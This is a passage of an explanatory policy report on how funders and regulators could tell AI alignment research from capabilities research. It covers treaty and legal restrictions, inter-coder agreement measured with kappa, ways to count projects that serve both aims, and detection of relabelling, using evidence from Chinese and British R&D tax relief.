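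The article on research has no express exemption for alignment research, even though Scher and colleagues suggest ending the restrictions once alignment researchers have a long record of success. Much alignment research would still be allowed, since the draft restricts only work that would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence or undermine verification. But according to the commentary on the article, the ban would need to cover all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train. Safety research with some chance of improving training could therefore be allowed under the article's wording but banned under the commentary's.

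Verification would rely partly on there being few experts. Scher and colleagues estimate that about 5,000 researchers work at the top AI companies, and that probably only hundreds are critical to the most advanced models. Inspectors could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. They would also check that every training run above 10²² operations used only methods from an approved list. Finding a new method would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research.

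Unlike the old list of germs, an approved list names what is allowed, and anything missing from it is forbidden in monitored training. Such a list is easy to check and hard to evade, but even a new method for making models honest would need approval. The technical body could grant exceptions for safety evaluations and other activities it considered safe, though the United States or China could veto these exceptions.

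The body could also change the boundaries of restricted research. In an urgent case, its director could do so immediately for 30 days, after which the change would lapse unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. This would help the treaty keep up with the technology, but a lawful experiment could become unlawful overnight. Researchers could ask the body to clarify or move a boundary.

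Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea", and that governments could abuse the power to track researchers. But they argue that an unrestricted race would concentrate far more power in the few people who control a superintelligence. Readers who think superintelligence is distant will see the harms of surveillance more clearly than the benefits. Verification could also fail, because intelligence agencies would probably notice large projects but might miss a few people developing a new approach on ordinary computers.

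### Free speech and secret research

An American law that kept AI research secret would also have to survive a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, call this the main legal obstacle to making research officially secret. Blocking publication in advance is a "prior restraint", which courts presume to be unconstitutional.

In 1971 the US government tried to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and lost in the Supreme Court. Mark and Scher take from that case the test that the government can block publication only if it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country or its people. Labelling research secret therefore does not by itself stop its publication, because the government also has to persuade a court to enforce the label.

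In 1979, the US government persuaded a federal judge to stop the magazine The Progressive from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government relied on a law that makes certain nuclear information secret from the moment somebody creates it. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so the Supreme Court never ruled on it. The case shows that a court may accept secrecy when the danger is clear, but that an order against one publisher may not keep the information secret.

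AI research would be harder to restrain than hydrogen bomb research. The bomb's destructive power was well known, but Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that there had been no comparable demonstration of what AI could do. Any harm from a research paper would also usually depend on other people's later decisions, so it would be hard to describe as direct or immediate.

Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, because people write and discuss them, but not the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. They rely partly on the case of Daniel Bernstein, who challenged a rule that required a licence to publish an encryption program. The courts treated human-readable code as speech, though the case isn't binding precedent. The First Amendment may therefore protect what a regulator most wants to control, since competitors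 need training algorithms to make the next model cheaper to train.

Licensing would be easier to defend than secrecy. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts expect of a licensing scheme that restrains speech: clear standards, prompt decisions, access to a court, and a government that has to justify each refusal. The biology policy would have difficulty meeting some of these, because its standards are vague and researchers have to analyse the risks of their own projects. It could probably still survive a legal challenge, because a government has more freedom to choose what it funds than to forbid speech.

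These objections are weaker against rules about conduct. Mark and Scher consider hardware to be outside the scope of the First Amendment, so a cap on compute for capabilities research should be easier to defend than a ban on papers. Amodei's proposed waiting period would also restrict how companies use a model, while leaving their staff free to publish.

### Acting only past a threshold

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, suggests preparing restrictions now and using them only if automated AI research becomes dangerous. It was responding to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for deliberately pacing AI development.

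Under IFP's plan, experts would first identify the automated research activities likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and compute to other uses, such as serving customers, building applications, making models safer or helping society withstand AI's effects.

Nothing below the threshold would be restricted. IFP considers this important because faster AI progress could bring economic growth and cures for diseases. It wants policies to target only serious and irreversible harms, to be worth having even if the risks never appear, and to avoid penalising cautious companies or creating a regulator that others could misuse. It also argues that without a plan, a frightened public might demand cruder measures, such as a ban on data centres.

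IFP leaves the thresholds open and recommends that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's AI testing body, develop them with companies and outside experts. This could be hard because current test results conflict. According to IFP, Anthropic's tests suggested that its latest models had moved capabilities onto a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent tests still showed no acceleration in August 2026. A threshold based on the speed of progress could have been crossed by one measure but not the other.

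Scher and colleagues would object that nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, so waiting for a threshold risks passing it. IFP accepts that progress could speed up suddenly, which is partly why it wants companies to disclose more about their automated research now. The choice between acting early and waiting for a threshold depends largely on whether anyone would notice the danger in time to respond. A threshold offers little protection if nobody would, but if someone would, acting early gives up useful research for little extra safety.

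### Projects B and F under each rule

Project B, on the internal circuits of a language model, and project F, on the theory of generalisation, are good tests for these rules because neither team is trying to make AI more capable, but the work of both might help others do so. In the earlier example, B had a 20% chance of being capabilities research and F had a 30% chance. For the biology rules, the table uses an invented AI version that replaces the listed agents with the largest models and the listed effects with big gains in general capability.

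| Rule | B Internal circuits | F Theory of generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Biology policy of 2012, adapted | Exempt, because nobody expects a big gain | Exempt, because it uses small networks |
| Biology policy of 2026, adapted | Needs review | Needs review |
| EU AI Act | Exempt until somebody uses the results in a product | Exempt until somebody uses the results in a product |
| US export controls | Excluded if the team intends to publish | Excluded if the team intends to publish |
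| Draft treaty, text of the article | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| Draft treaty, commentary | Probably restricted | Probably restricted |
| Secrecy order under the First Amendment | Courts would probably refuse it | Courts would probably refuse it |
| IFP, below the threshold | Unrestricted | Unrestricted |
| IFP, past the threshold | Could receive extra staff and compute | Could lose resources if AI agents do the research |

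B and F get the same result under nearly every rule, even though only B has a safety purpose. The biology tests are based on possible harm, and the exemptions on publication or use. IFP's plan is the only entry in the table that would clearly favour B for making AI safer, and it would do so only after AI had crossed a threshold.

The strictest rules would also be hardest to enforce against project F, because team F could do much of its work on paper. Team B needs access to a large model, so an inspector could find its work in a company's computing records. A ban would stop theorists who obey the law or want to publish, but could miss one who works alone and sells the result to an AI company.

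## Coding mixed projects, testing agreement and detecting relabelling

Whichever rule a funder, company or regulator chooses, coders may read it differently, and teams that want a particular label may rewrite their project descriptions to get it. Clearer rules and training reduce disagreements between coders. Relabelling is harder to deal with because two coders who believe the same misleading description will agree with each other.

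### From a rulebook to final codes

A workable procedure has six steps:

1. Write a rulebook that defines each category and gives borderline examples, with the decision and the reason for it.
2. Pick a random sample of projects and have two coders label them without seeing each other's answers.
3. Measure how well the coders agree, and find out why they disagreed about the rest.
4. Revise the rulebook and test it on new projects, since the coders have already discussed the old ones.
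5. Code the remaining projects, using two coders for some of them to check that standards aren't drifting.
6. Let teams appeal to somebody who did not choose the original label.

The borderline examples matter most. A rule that "AI critics count as alignment research" would leave project C open to dispute. A better rule would count using critics to help people check code as alignment research, using them to clean training data as capabilities research, and training them as mixed. The rulebook should also specify what evidence coders may use, because a coder who reads only abstracts will often disagree with one who reads budgets and research plans, even if they share a definition.

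Large coding projects need a lot of support. For *Community and partner engagement in dissemination and implementation research*, a study of NIH grants, 21 coders read the proposals, with two assigned to each. The study team trained them by video and held three sessions to answer questions about the definitions. It then sent everyone the recordings and notes on the points it had clarified. If two coders couldn't agree after discussing a grant, a third helped them settle it.

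Appeals can bias the totals, because teams rarely appeal against a label that helps them. Suppose coders mislabel ten safety projects as capabilities research and ten capabilities projects as safety research. These errors cancel out in the totals. If all ten safety teams appeal and win, but the capabilities teams don't appeal, the safety total is then ten projects too high. The funder could limit this bias by also rechecking a random sample of favourable labels.

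### Agreement beyond chance

Two people who labelled projects by tossing coins would still agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa is a measure of agreement that allows for this. Suppose two coders label 100 projects:

| | Coder 2: alignment | Coder 2: capabilities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coder 1: alignment** | 40 | 15 | 55 |
| **Coder 1: capabilities** | 10 | 35 | 45 |
| **Total** | 50 | 50 | 100 |

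They agree about 75 projects, so their raw agreement is 0.75. If their choices were unrelated, both would say "alignment" for 0.55 × 0.50 = 0.275 of the projects and "capabilities" for 0.45 × 0.50 = 0.225. Chance agreement is therefore 0.50, and

kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. These coders achieved half of the agreement possible beyond chance.

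Their totals are close, at 55 and 50 alignment projects, even though they disagree about a quarter of the individual projects. This level of agreement may be good enough for yearly statistics, but it would be hard to defend in a grant programme, where the outcome of one application in four would depend on who read it.

Coders can use their disagreements to improve the rulebook. If 15 of the 25 disagreements concern preference training, a clear rule on it might settle them. On a similar new sample, raw agreement would then rise to 0.90 and kappa to about 0.80. But kappa is uncertain in a small sample. With 100 projects, the margin of error on the original kappa of 0.50 is about 0.17 in either direction, and halving that margin would take 400 projects.

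Kappa can also be low when coders rarely disagree. Suppose two coders classify 100 projects. Both label 2 of them "alignment" and 90 "capabilities", and they disagree on the other 8, with each coder calling four of them alignment. They agree 92% of the time, but they would agree 89% by chance, so kappa is only 0.29. The low kappa is a useful warning, because they agree on just 2 of the 10 projects that either of them called alignment research. Anyone coding all of machine learning, where safety is a small minority of papers, would face the same problem.

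### How well people agree

Coders can agree very well about a simple question. For *Mapping public health research across the National Institute for Health Research 2006–2013*, a second coder with no expertise in public health judged whether each of 200 random projects from a British funder was public health research, and disagreed with the first coder about only six (a kappa of 0.94). But the researchers wrote their own criteria, and they note that no universally recognised criteria exist. Another team could write different criteria, agree just as well and report a different total.

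Agreement between coders usually falls as categories become finer. In *Industry and Occupation in the Electronic Health Record*, two investigators coded 359 answers about people's work. Their kappa was 0.84 with broad two-digit codes and 0.58 with detailed four-digit codes. Coders of AI research might likewise agree on which projects are safety research but disagree on which of those are alignment research.

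A kappa score can also help a team decide how much checking a task needs. In *Clarifying the concept of a learning health system for healthcare delivery organizations*, two people coded every publication and compared their answers about once a week. Halfway through, the team measured agreement on ten publications to see whether one person could finish the job. Kappa was 0.705, and the team decided the task was complex enough to keep both coders.

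One study of health grants called a kappa of 0.705 "moderate" agreement, while another called 0.71 "good". A funder should therefore choose its minimum kappa before coding begins, so that the results can't influence the choice.

### Language models as coders

*National Institutes of Health funding for venous thromboembolism research*, the study that called 0.71 "good", tested a language model while examining how much NIH spends on research into blood clots in veins. A database search narrowed about 797,000 grants to 2,130 possible ones, and the model classified 1,114 of these as relevant. Two people also coded the grants from 2015. Their kappa with each other was 0.95, but a three-coder version of kappa that included the model was 0.71. The three-coder figure is roughly an average over the pairs, so the model's kappa with each person was probably only about 0.6.

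Models can also miss rare categories entirely. In *Automating Motivational Interviewing Coding in Adolescent Substance Use Prevention*, an AI coder and two people classified messages written in the style of motivational interviewing, a form of counselling. On the most common categories, the AI coder's kappa with the people was between 0.66 and 0.91. It never identified a "complex reflection", a reply that adds meaning to what the other person said, so its kappa for that category was zero. The two people also had trouble agreeing on reflections, with a kappa of 0.55 for complex ones and 0.25 for simple ones. A model that did well on AI safety papers overall could miss most of a small subfield such as agent foundations.

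*Coexistence of AI Nurse and AI-Simulated Patient in Nursing Education* reports a better result for two Claude models, which classified remarks from simulated nursing conversations with a kappa of 0.742. Two nursing experts achieved a similar 0.770 on a different sample. But the models' score measures only how well they agreed with each other, and two models from the same company may make the same mistakes. A funder should therefore compare a model's classifications with people's before relying on it. The experts agreed least about the categories that required the most inference, and deciding whether a project mainly serves alignment also requires a lot of inference.

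AshleyBanksNIHR, who published an automatic coder for British health research, warns that its performance reflects how consistently people coded the data it was trained on. Categories that people found ambiguous are also harder for the program.

None of these programs sorted alignment research from capabilities research, and newer models may do better. A model could sensibly serve as a second coder on every project. If it disagreed with the human coder about 150 of 1,000 projects, another person would need to read only those 150. This would not catch mistakes they both made, so somebody should also check a random sample of the projects they agreed on.

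### Four ways to count mixed projects

Some disagreements arise because a project really does serve two purposes. Suppose coders decide that projects A and C in the invented portfolio advance both alignment and capabilities, with alignment as the declared main purpose. B and D count as alignment, E as capabilities, and F as unknown. The funder can report the same decisions in four ways:

| Treatment | Alignment | Capabilities | Both | Unknown | Sum |
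|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main purpose only | 70 | 25 | | 5 | 100 |
| Several labels | 70 | 75 | | 5 | 150 |
| Fractional shares, with A and C at 40% alignment | 40 | 55 | | 5 | 100 |
| Separate "both" class | 20 | 25 | 50 | 5 | 100 |

**Main purpose only** is the simplest treatment, and its totals add up. But it leaves out the capabilities side of A and C, which together make up half the portfolio. A slight change in how team A describes its priorities could also move 30 units from one column to the other.

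**Several labels** record every purpose, so a reader can see that 75 units went to work that advances capabilities. But the amounts under each label add up to more than the money spent, as they do in NIH's disease totals.

**Fractional shares** add up and give partial credit, but somebody has to choose the fractions. British health funders avoid this choice by splitting each project equally among its codes. *A 10-year impact assessment of the Efficacy and Mechanism Evaluation (EME) programme* points out that this assigns 25% of a project with four codes to each code, whatever their real importance. The 40% in the table is the European Union's climate coefficient, which has no special justification for AI.

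**A separate "both" class** avoids false precision. Coders can report that at least 20 units went to alignment alone and that at most 75, including the unknown project F, served alignment at all. But the class treats a project that is 95% capabilities research the same as an evenly balanced one. Coders also need a rule for how large a side effect must be to put a project in the class, or nearly every project will end up there.

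If coders record all the labels, the main purpose and an estimated share for each project, the funder can calculate any of the four totals later. This takes more work and gives coders more to disagree about. Kappa is a poor measure of agreement on shares because it treats the difference between 40% and 45% as just as serious as the difference between 40% and 100%. The average difference between the coders' estimates would be more informative.

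### The portfolio under each scheme

The choice of scheme can matter even more than the treatment of mixed projects. This table shows how much counts as alignment or safety research under the main schemes. The last column uses shares of chip-hours instead of cost.

| Project | Cost | Declared purpose | Partial shares | Method | Measured effect | Uses by year 10 | Chip-hours exempt from a cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
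| A Preference training | 30 | 30 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 30 | 0 |
| B Internal circuits | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | not measured | 0 | 6 |
| C AI critics | 20 | 20 | 8 | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| D Defences against bypassing refusals | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6 |
| E Practice environments for software | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F Theory of generalisation | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not measured | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **100** | **70** | **40** | **20** | **30** | **40** | **13** |

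The partial shares count 40% of A and C and all of B and D. Under the method rule, a project must target worst cases or study what happens inside a model. The measured effect is the safety gain beyond what the capability gain would predict. The exemptions follow Westover and Sheffield's definition.

The costs, test results and later uses in the table are all invented for illustration, so it can't show how far apart the schemes would be for a real funder. It does show that the whole gap between 70% by declared purpose and 20% by method comes from projects A and C. Every scheme counts project D in full, and none counts project E.

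Even if two coders agreed perfectly within every column, with a kappa of 1, the totals would still differ this much. A published alignment share therefore means little unless the publisher states which scheme it used. A team or company that benefits from a high share will prefer the scheme that gives 70%, and under that scheme it can raise the share further just by changing how it describes its work.

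### Chinese companies and the research threshold

Tax records provide some of the best evidence on relabelling, because many governments give tax breaks for R&D. China's InnoCom programme taxed approved high-tech companies at 15%, compared with a standard rate of 25% after 2008. To qualify, small companies had to spend at least 6% of their revenue on R&D, medium ones 4% and large ones 3%.

Suppose a large company has sales of 1 billion yuan, profits of 100 million and R&D spending of 22 million, or 2.2% of sales. If it moves 8 million yuan of office salaries and travel costs into its R&D account, its reported R&D spending reaches 3% of sales. Its tax falls from 25 million yuan to 15 million, although it has done no extra research.

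*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) examined tax records covering about 300,000 companies a year from 2008 to 2011. Unusually many companies reported R&D just above the tax-cut threshold for their own size, but not just above the thresholds for other sizes. Before 2008, large foreign-owned companies paid low taxes and showed no such pattern. After they lost that advantage, they began to cluster at the 3% threshold. The tax cut is therefore by far the most likely explanation.

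Companies could cluster at a threshold by relabelling other costs or by doing more research, so Chen and colleagues looked at the account from which costs could most easily have been moved. Chinese accounting rules list R&D under administrative expenses, next to items such as office equipment and business travel. Other administrative expenses dropped abruptly at the thresholds. For large companies, the drop was 0.8% of sales, about a quarter of the R&D they needed to qualify. The researchers found no sign that companies had manipulated their sales figures instead.

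Chen and colleagues then modelled how companies choose between doing research and relabelling other costs as research, and estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported R&D. Companies relabelled costs even though they had to pass a special audit to join the programme, perhaps because an auditor can't easily tell whether a particular salary paid for research.

The estimate depends on the model. The drop in administrative expenses would overstate the relabelling if some companies moved real resources from administration to research, or started recording research they had previously left out. The programme also produced some real research, which a funder would lose by abolishing every incentive that led to relabelling.

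### Britain's random audits

Britain gives tax relief to companies whose projects try to advance science or technology by resolving an uncertainty. HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, once estimated that error and fraud made up 3.6% of the cost of this relief in 2020–21. After it fully audited a random sample of 500 claims from small and medium-sized companies, its estimate rose to 16.7%, or £1.13 billion (HMRC, 2023). The sample excluded large companies, whose errors HMRC estimated from past checks and other tax data.

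A second random audit put the figure for 2021–22 at 17.6%. According to HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024), 49% of the smaller companies' claims were fully correct. Another 21% included some research but claimed too much, and 30% included no qualifying research.

Most of these claimants were probably not dishonest. HMRC found signs of fraud in fewer than 10% of the audited claims and attributes the rest to behaviour ranging from honest mistakes to carelessness. In one of its examples, an adviser suggests to a small restaurant that developing recipes counts as R&D. The restaurant receives £4,000 in relief, pays the adviser £1,600, and later has to repay the full £4,000 with interest. Its cooks did nothing new, and the owner may have sincerely believed the adviser.

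The problem has since shrunk. HMRC's *Annual Report and Accounts 2025 to 2026* estimates error and fraud at 6.4% for 2023–24, or £493 million, with a range of 3.8% to 11.1%. For large companies, experienced staff now review random samples of claims, which HMRC considers more reliable than its old method. HMRC has not yet measured 2024–25 or 2025–26, but gives an illustrative figure of 5.3% for both years. The National Audit Office's *HM Revenue & Customs 2025-26 accounts* reports that the remaining errors were serious enough for the government's chief auditor to qualify his opinion on those accounts.

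HMRC made several changes at about the same time, so it is hard to tell which of them worked. It hired more staff and required companies to submit claims digitally, with details of the research and the name of any adviser. The government also made the relief for smaller companies less generous, which reduced the reward for a bad claim.

### Signs of relabelling in AI research

Grant applicants and AI companies could both relabel existing work as safety research. An applicant can add a paragraph about safety to an old proposal, as team E did in the earlier example. A company can move shared costs, such as general model testing, into its safety budget.

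Suppose a regulator requires 25% of research compute to go to safety, and a company reports these shares:

| | Before the rule | After, with relabelling | After, with more safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 22% | 25% | 25% |
| General testing | 10% | 7% | 10% |
| Capabilities | 68% | 68% | 65% |

The safety share is 25% in both of the later columns, so only the other rows show whether the company has given up any capabilities research. Even then, the company might argue that part of its general testing was always safety work that it had previously undercounted, the same uncertainty that Chen and colleagues faced. An auditor would have to look at the tests themselves.

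Other signs also have innocent explanations:

| Sign | Innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Many projects sit just above a threshold | Teams did extra safety work to reach it | Whether a related category shrank by the same amount |
| An unchanged team gives its project a new title | The team found a safety use for its methods | Whether its experiments and milestones changed |
| First-time applicants rush in when money appears | New researchers are entering the field | A random sample of their projects |
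| One adviser submits many similar applications | The adviser specialises in the subject | Whether the projects differ as much as the teams do |

Clustering at a threshold would be easiest to see in a grant programme with thousands of applicants. There are too few leading AI companies for a comparison like the Chinese one, but a regulator could look at one company's reports over time. A safety share that stays between 25.0% and 25.3% every fortnight would suggest that somebody is managing the figure, though a company honestly aiming for 25% might produce the same pattern.

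The British audits give some idea of how useful such signs are. In the second audit, 64% of the value of first-time claims was wrong, compared with 21% for companies that had claimed before. The figure was 91% for hotels and catering and 15% for manufacturing, though the 91% probably rests on few audits. Using a specialist adviser was a much weaker sign, with 28% wrong for companies that used one and 21% for those that didn't. Funders should use these signs to decide what to check, not to reject applications, because a rule against first-time applicants would shut out the new researchers that many safety funders want to attract.

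### Remedies and what they cost

Random audits are the best way to find out how common relabelling is. HMRC also checks claims that look risky, and in 2023–24 it corrected 77% of the claims it checked. In HMRC's second random audit, only about half of the claims contained errors. Risk-based checks find more errors per hour of work, but they can't measure the overall rate, so a funder needs both. A regulator auditing AI companies could examine a random sample of projects at every company.

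Audits also burden people who have done nothing wrong. HMRC made 9,700 checks in 2023–24, and about 2,200 of them (23%) led to no correction. The average check took 246 days, although HMRC tries to close checks on correct claims quickly. A company can survive such a delay more easily than a small research group with a one-year grant. In Taxation's *Learning from the R&D tax relief enquiry process*, an adviser complained that the random audits were catching genuine claims. Advisers have an interest in fewer checks, but random audits do have to include honest claimants to measure the error rate.

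The work also needs many trained people. HMRC increased its R&D compliance staff from about 100 in 2020–21 to more than 500. Its checks identified £441 million in incorrect claims in 2023–24, but it also upheld 207 of the 475 complaints it decided that year. Companies that dispute a decision can ask for a review by staff who did not make it, and then go to an independent tribunal. Of 251 completed reviews, 214 left the original decision unchanged. An AI funder would need a similar appeals process, with reviewers who understand the research.

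Classifying projects before money depends on the result removes much of the incentive to relabel them. A regulator could have coders classify two years of a company's past projects before announcing a quota, then look for later projects that resemble the earlier ones but have a different label. This would work best if companies didn't expect a quota, but AI companies already know that governments are considering quotas. The classifications also become outdated as research changes.

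A team can also get a decision on its own project in advance. In May 2026 HMRC began a pilot in which smaller companies can ask, before claiming tax relief, whether a project meets the definition of R&D, according to Bloomberg Tax's *HMRC Launches Advance Assurance Service for R&D Tax Claims* (2026). HMRC aims to answer within 40 days if it receives full and accurate information. For AI research, an early answer would protect honest teams from an unexpected classification later, but it would have to lapse if the project changed.

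Funders can also test whether a label depends on a proposal's wording. They could remove the title, the team's name and general statements about safety from a sample of proposals, and have new coders classify what remains. If many labels change, the original coders relied too much on the removed text. The test would be cheap to run with a language model. It suits classification by method better than classification by declared purpose, because the removed statements may be the only evidence of purpose.

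Penalties discourage deliberate relabelling only if they are large compared with the chance of getting caught. HMRC checked 17% of claims in 2023–24. Suppose each claim has that chance of a check, and a check always detects relabelling. A company that wrongly claims £1 keeps it with probability 0.83. With probability 0.17, it repays the £1 and also pays a penalty P. Cheating stops being profitable on average when

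0.17 × P > 0.83, or P > £4.88

The penalty would have to be nearly five times the amount claimed. If auditors checked half of all claims, a penalty equal to the claim would be enough. Large penalties also frighten honest teams whose projects are borderline, and they do little to reduce sincere mistakes, which a clearer rulebook could prevent. HMRC therefore penalises companies only for careless or deliberate errors, and the maximum penalty is higher for more serious behaviour.

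Replacing a sharp threshold with gradual credit would reduce the reward for relabelling the last few costs needed to reach it. In the Chinese example, 8 million yuan of relabelled expenses saved the company 10 million in tax, because the lower rate applied to all its profits. But Chen and colleagues found that a threshold can work better than a gradual tax credit when relabelling is easy, because a credit open to every company spreads inspectors across many of them, while a threshold lets inspectors concentrate on the few that apply. This advantage matters for a grant programme with thousands of applicants, but much less for a handful of leading AI companies, which a regulator could inspect closely under either system.
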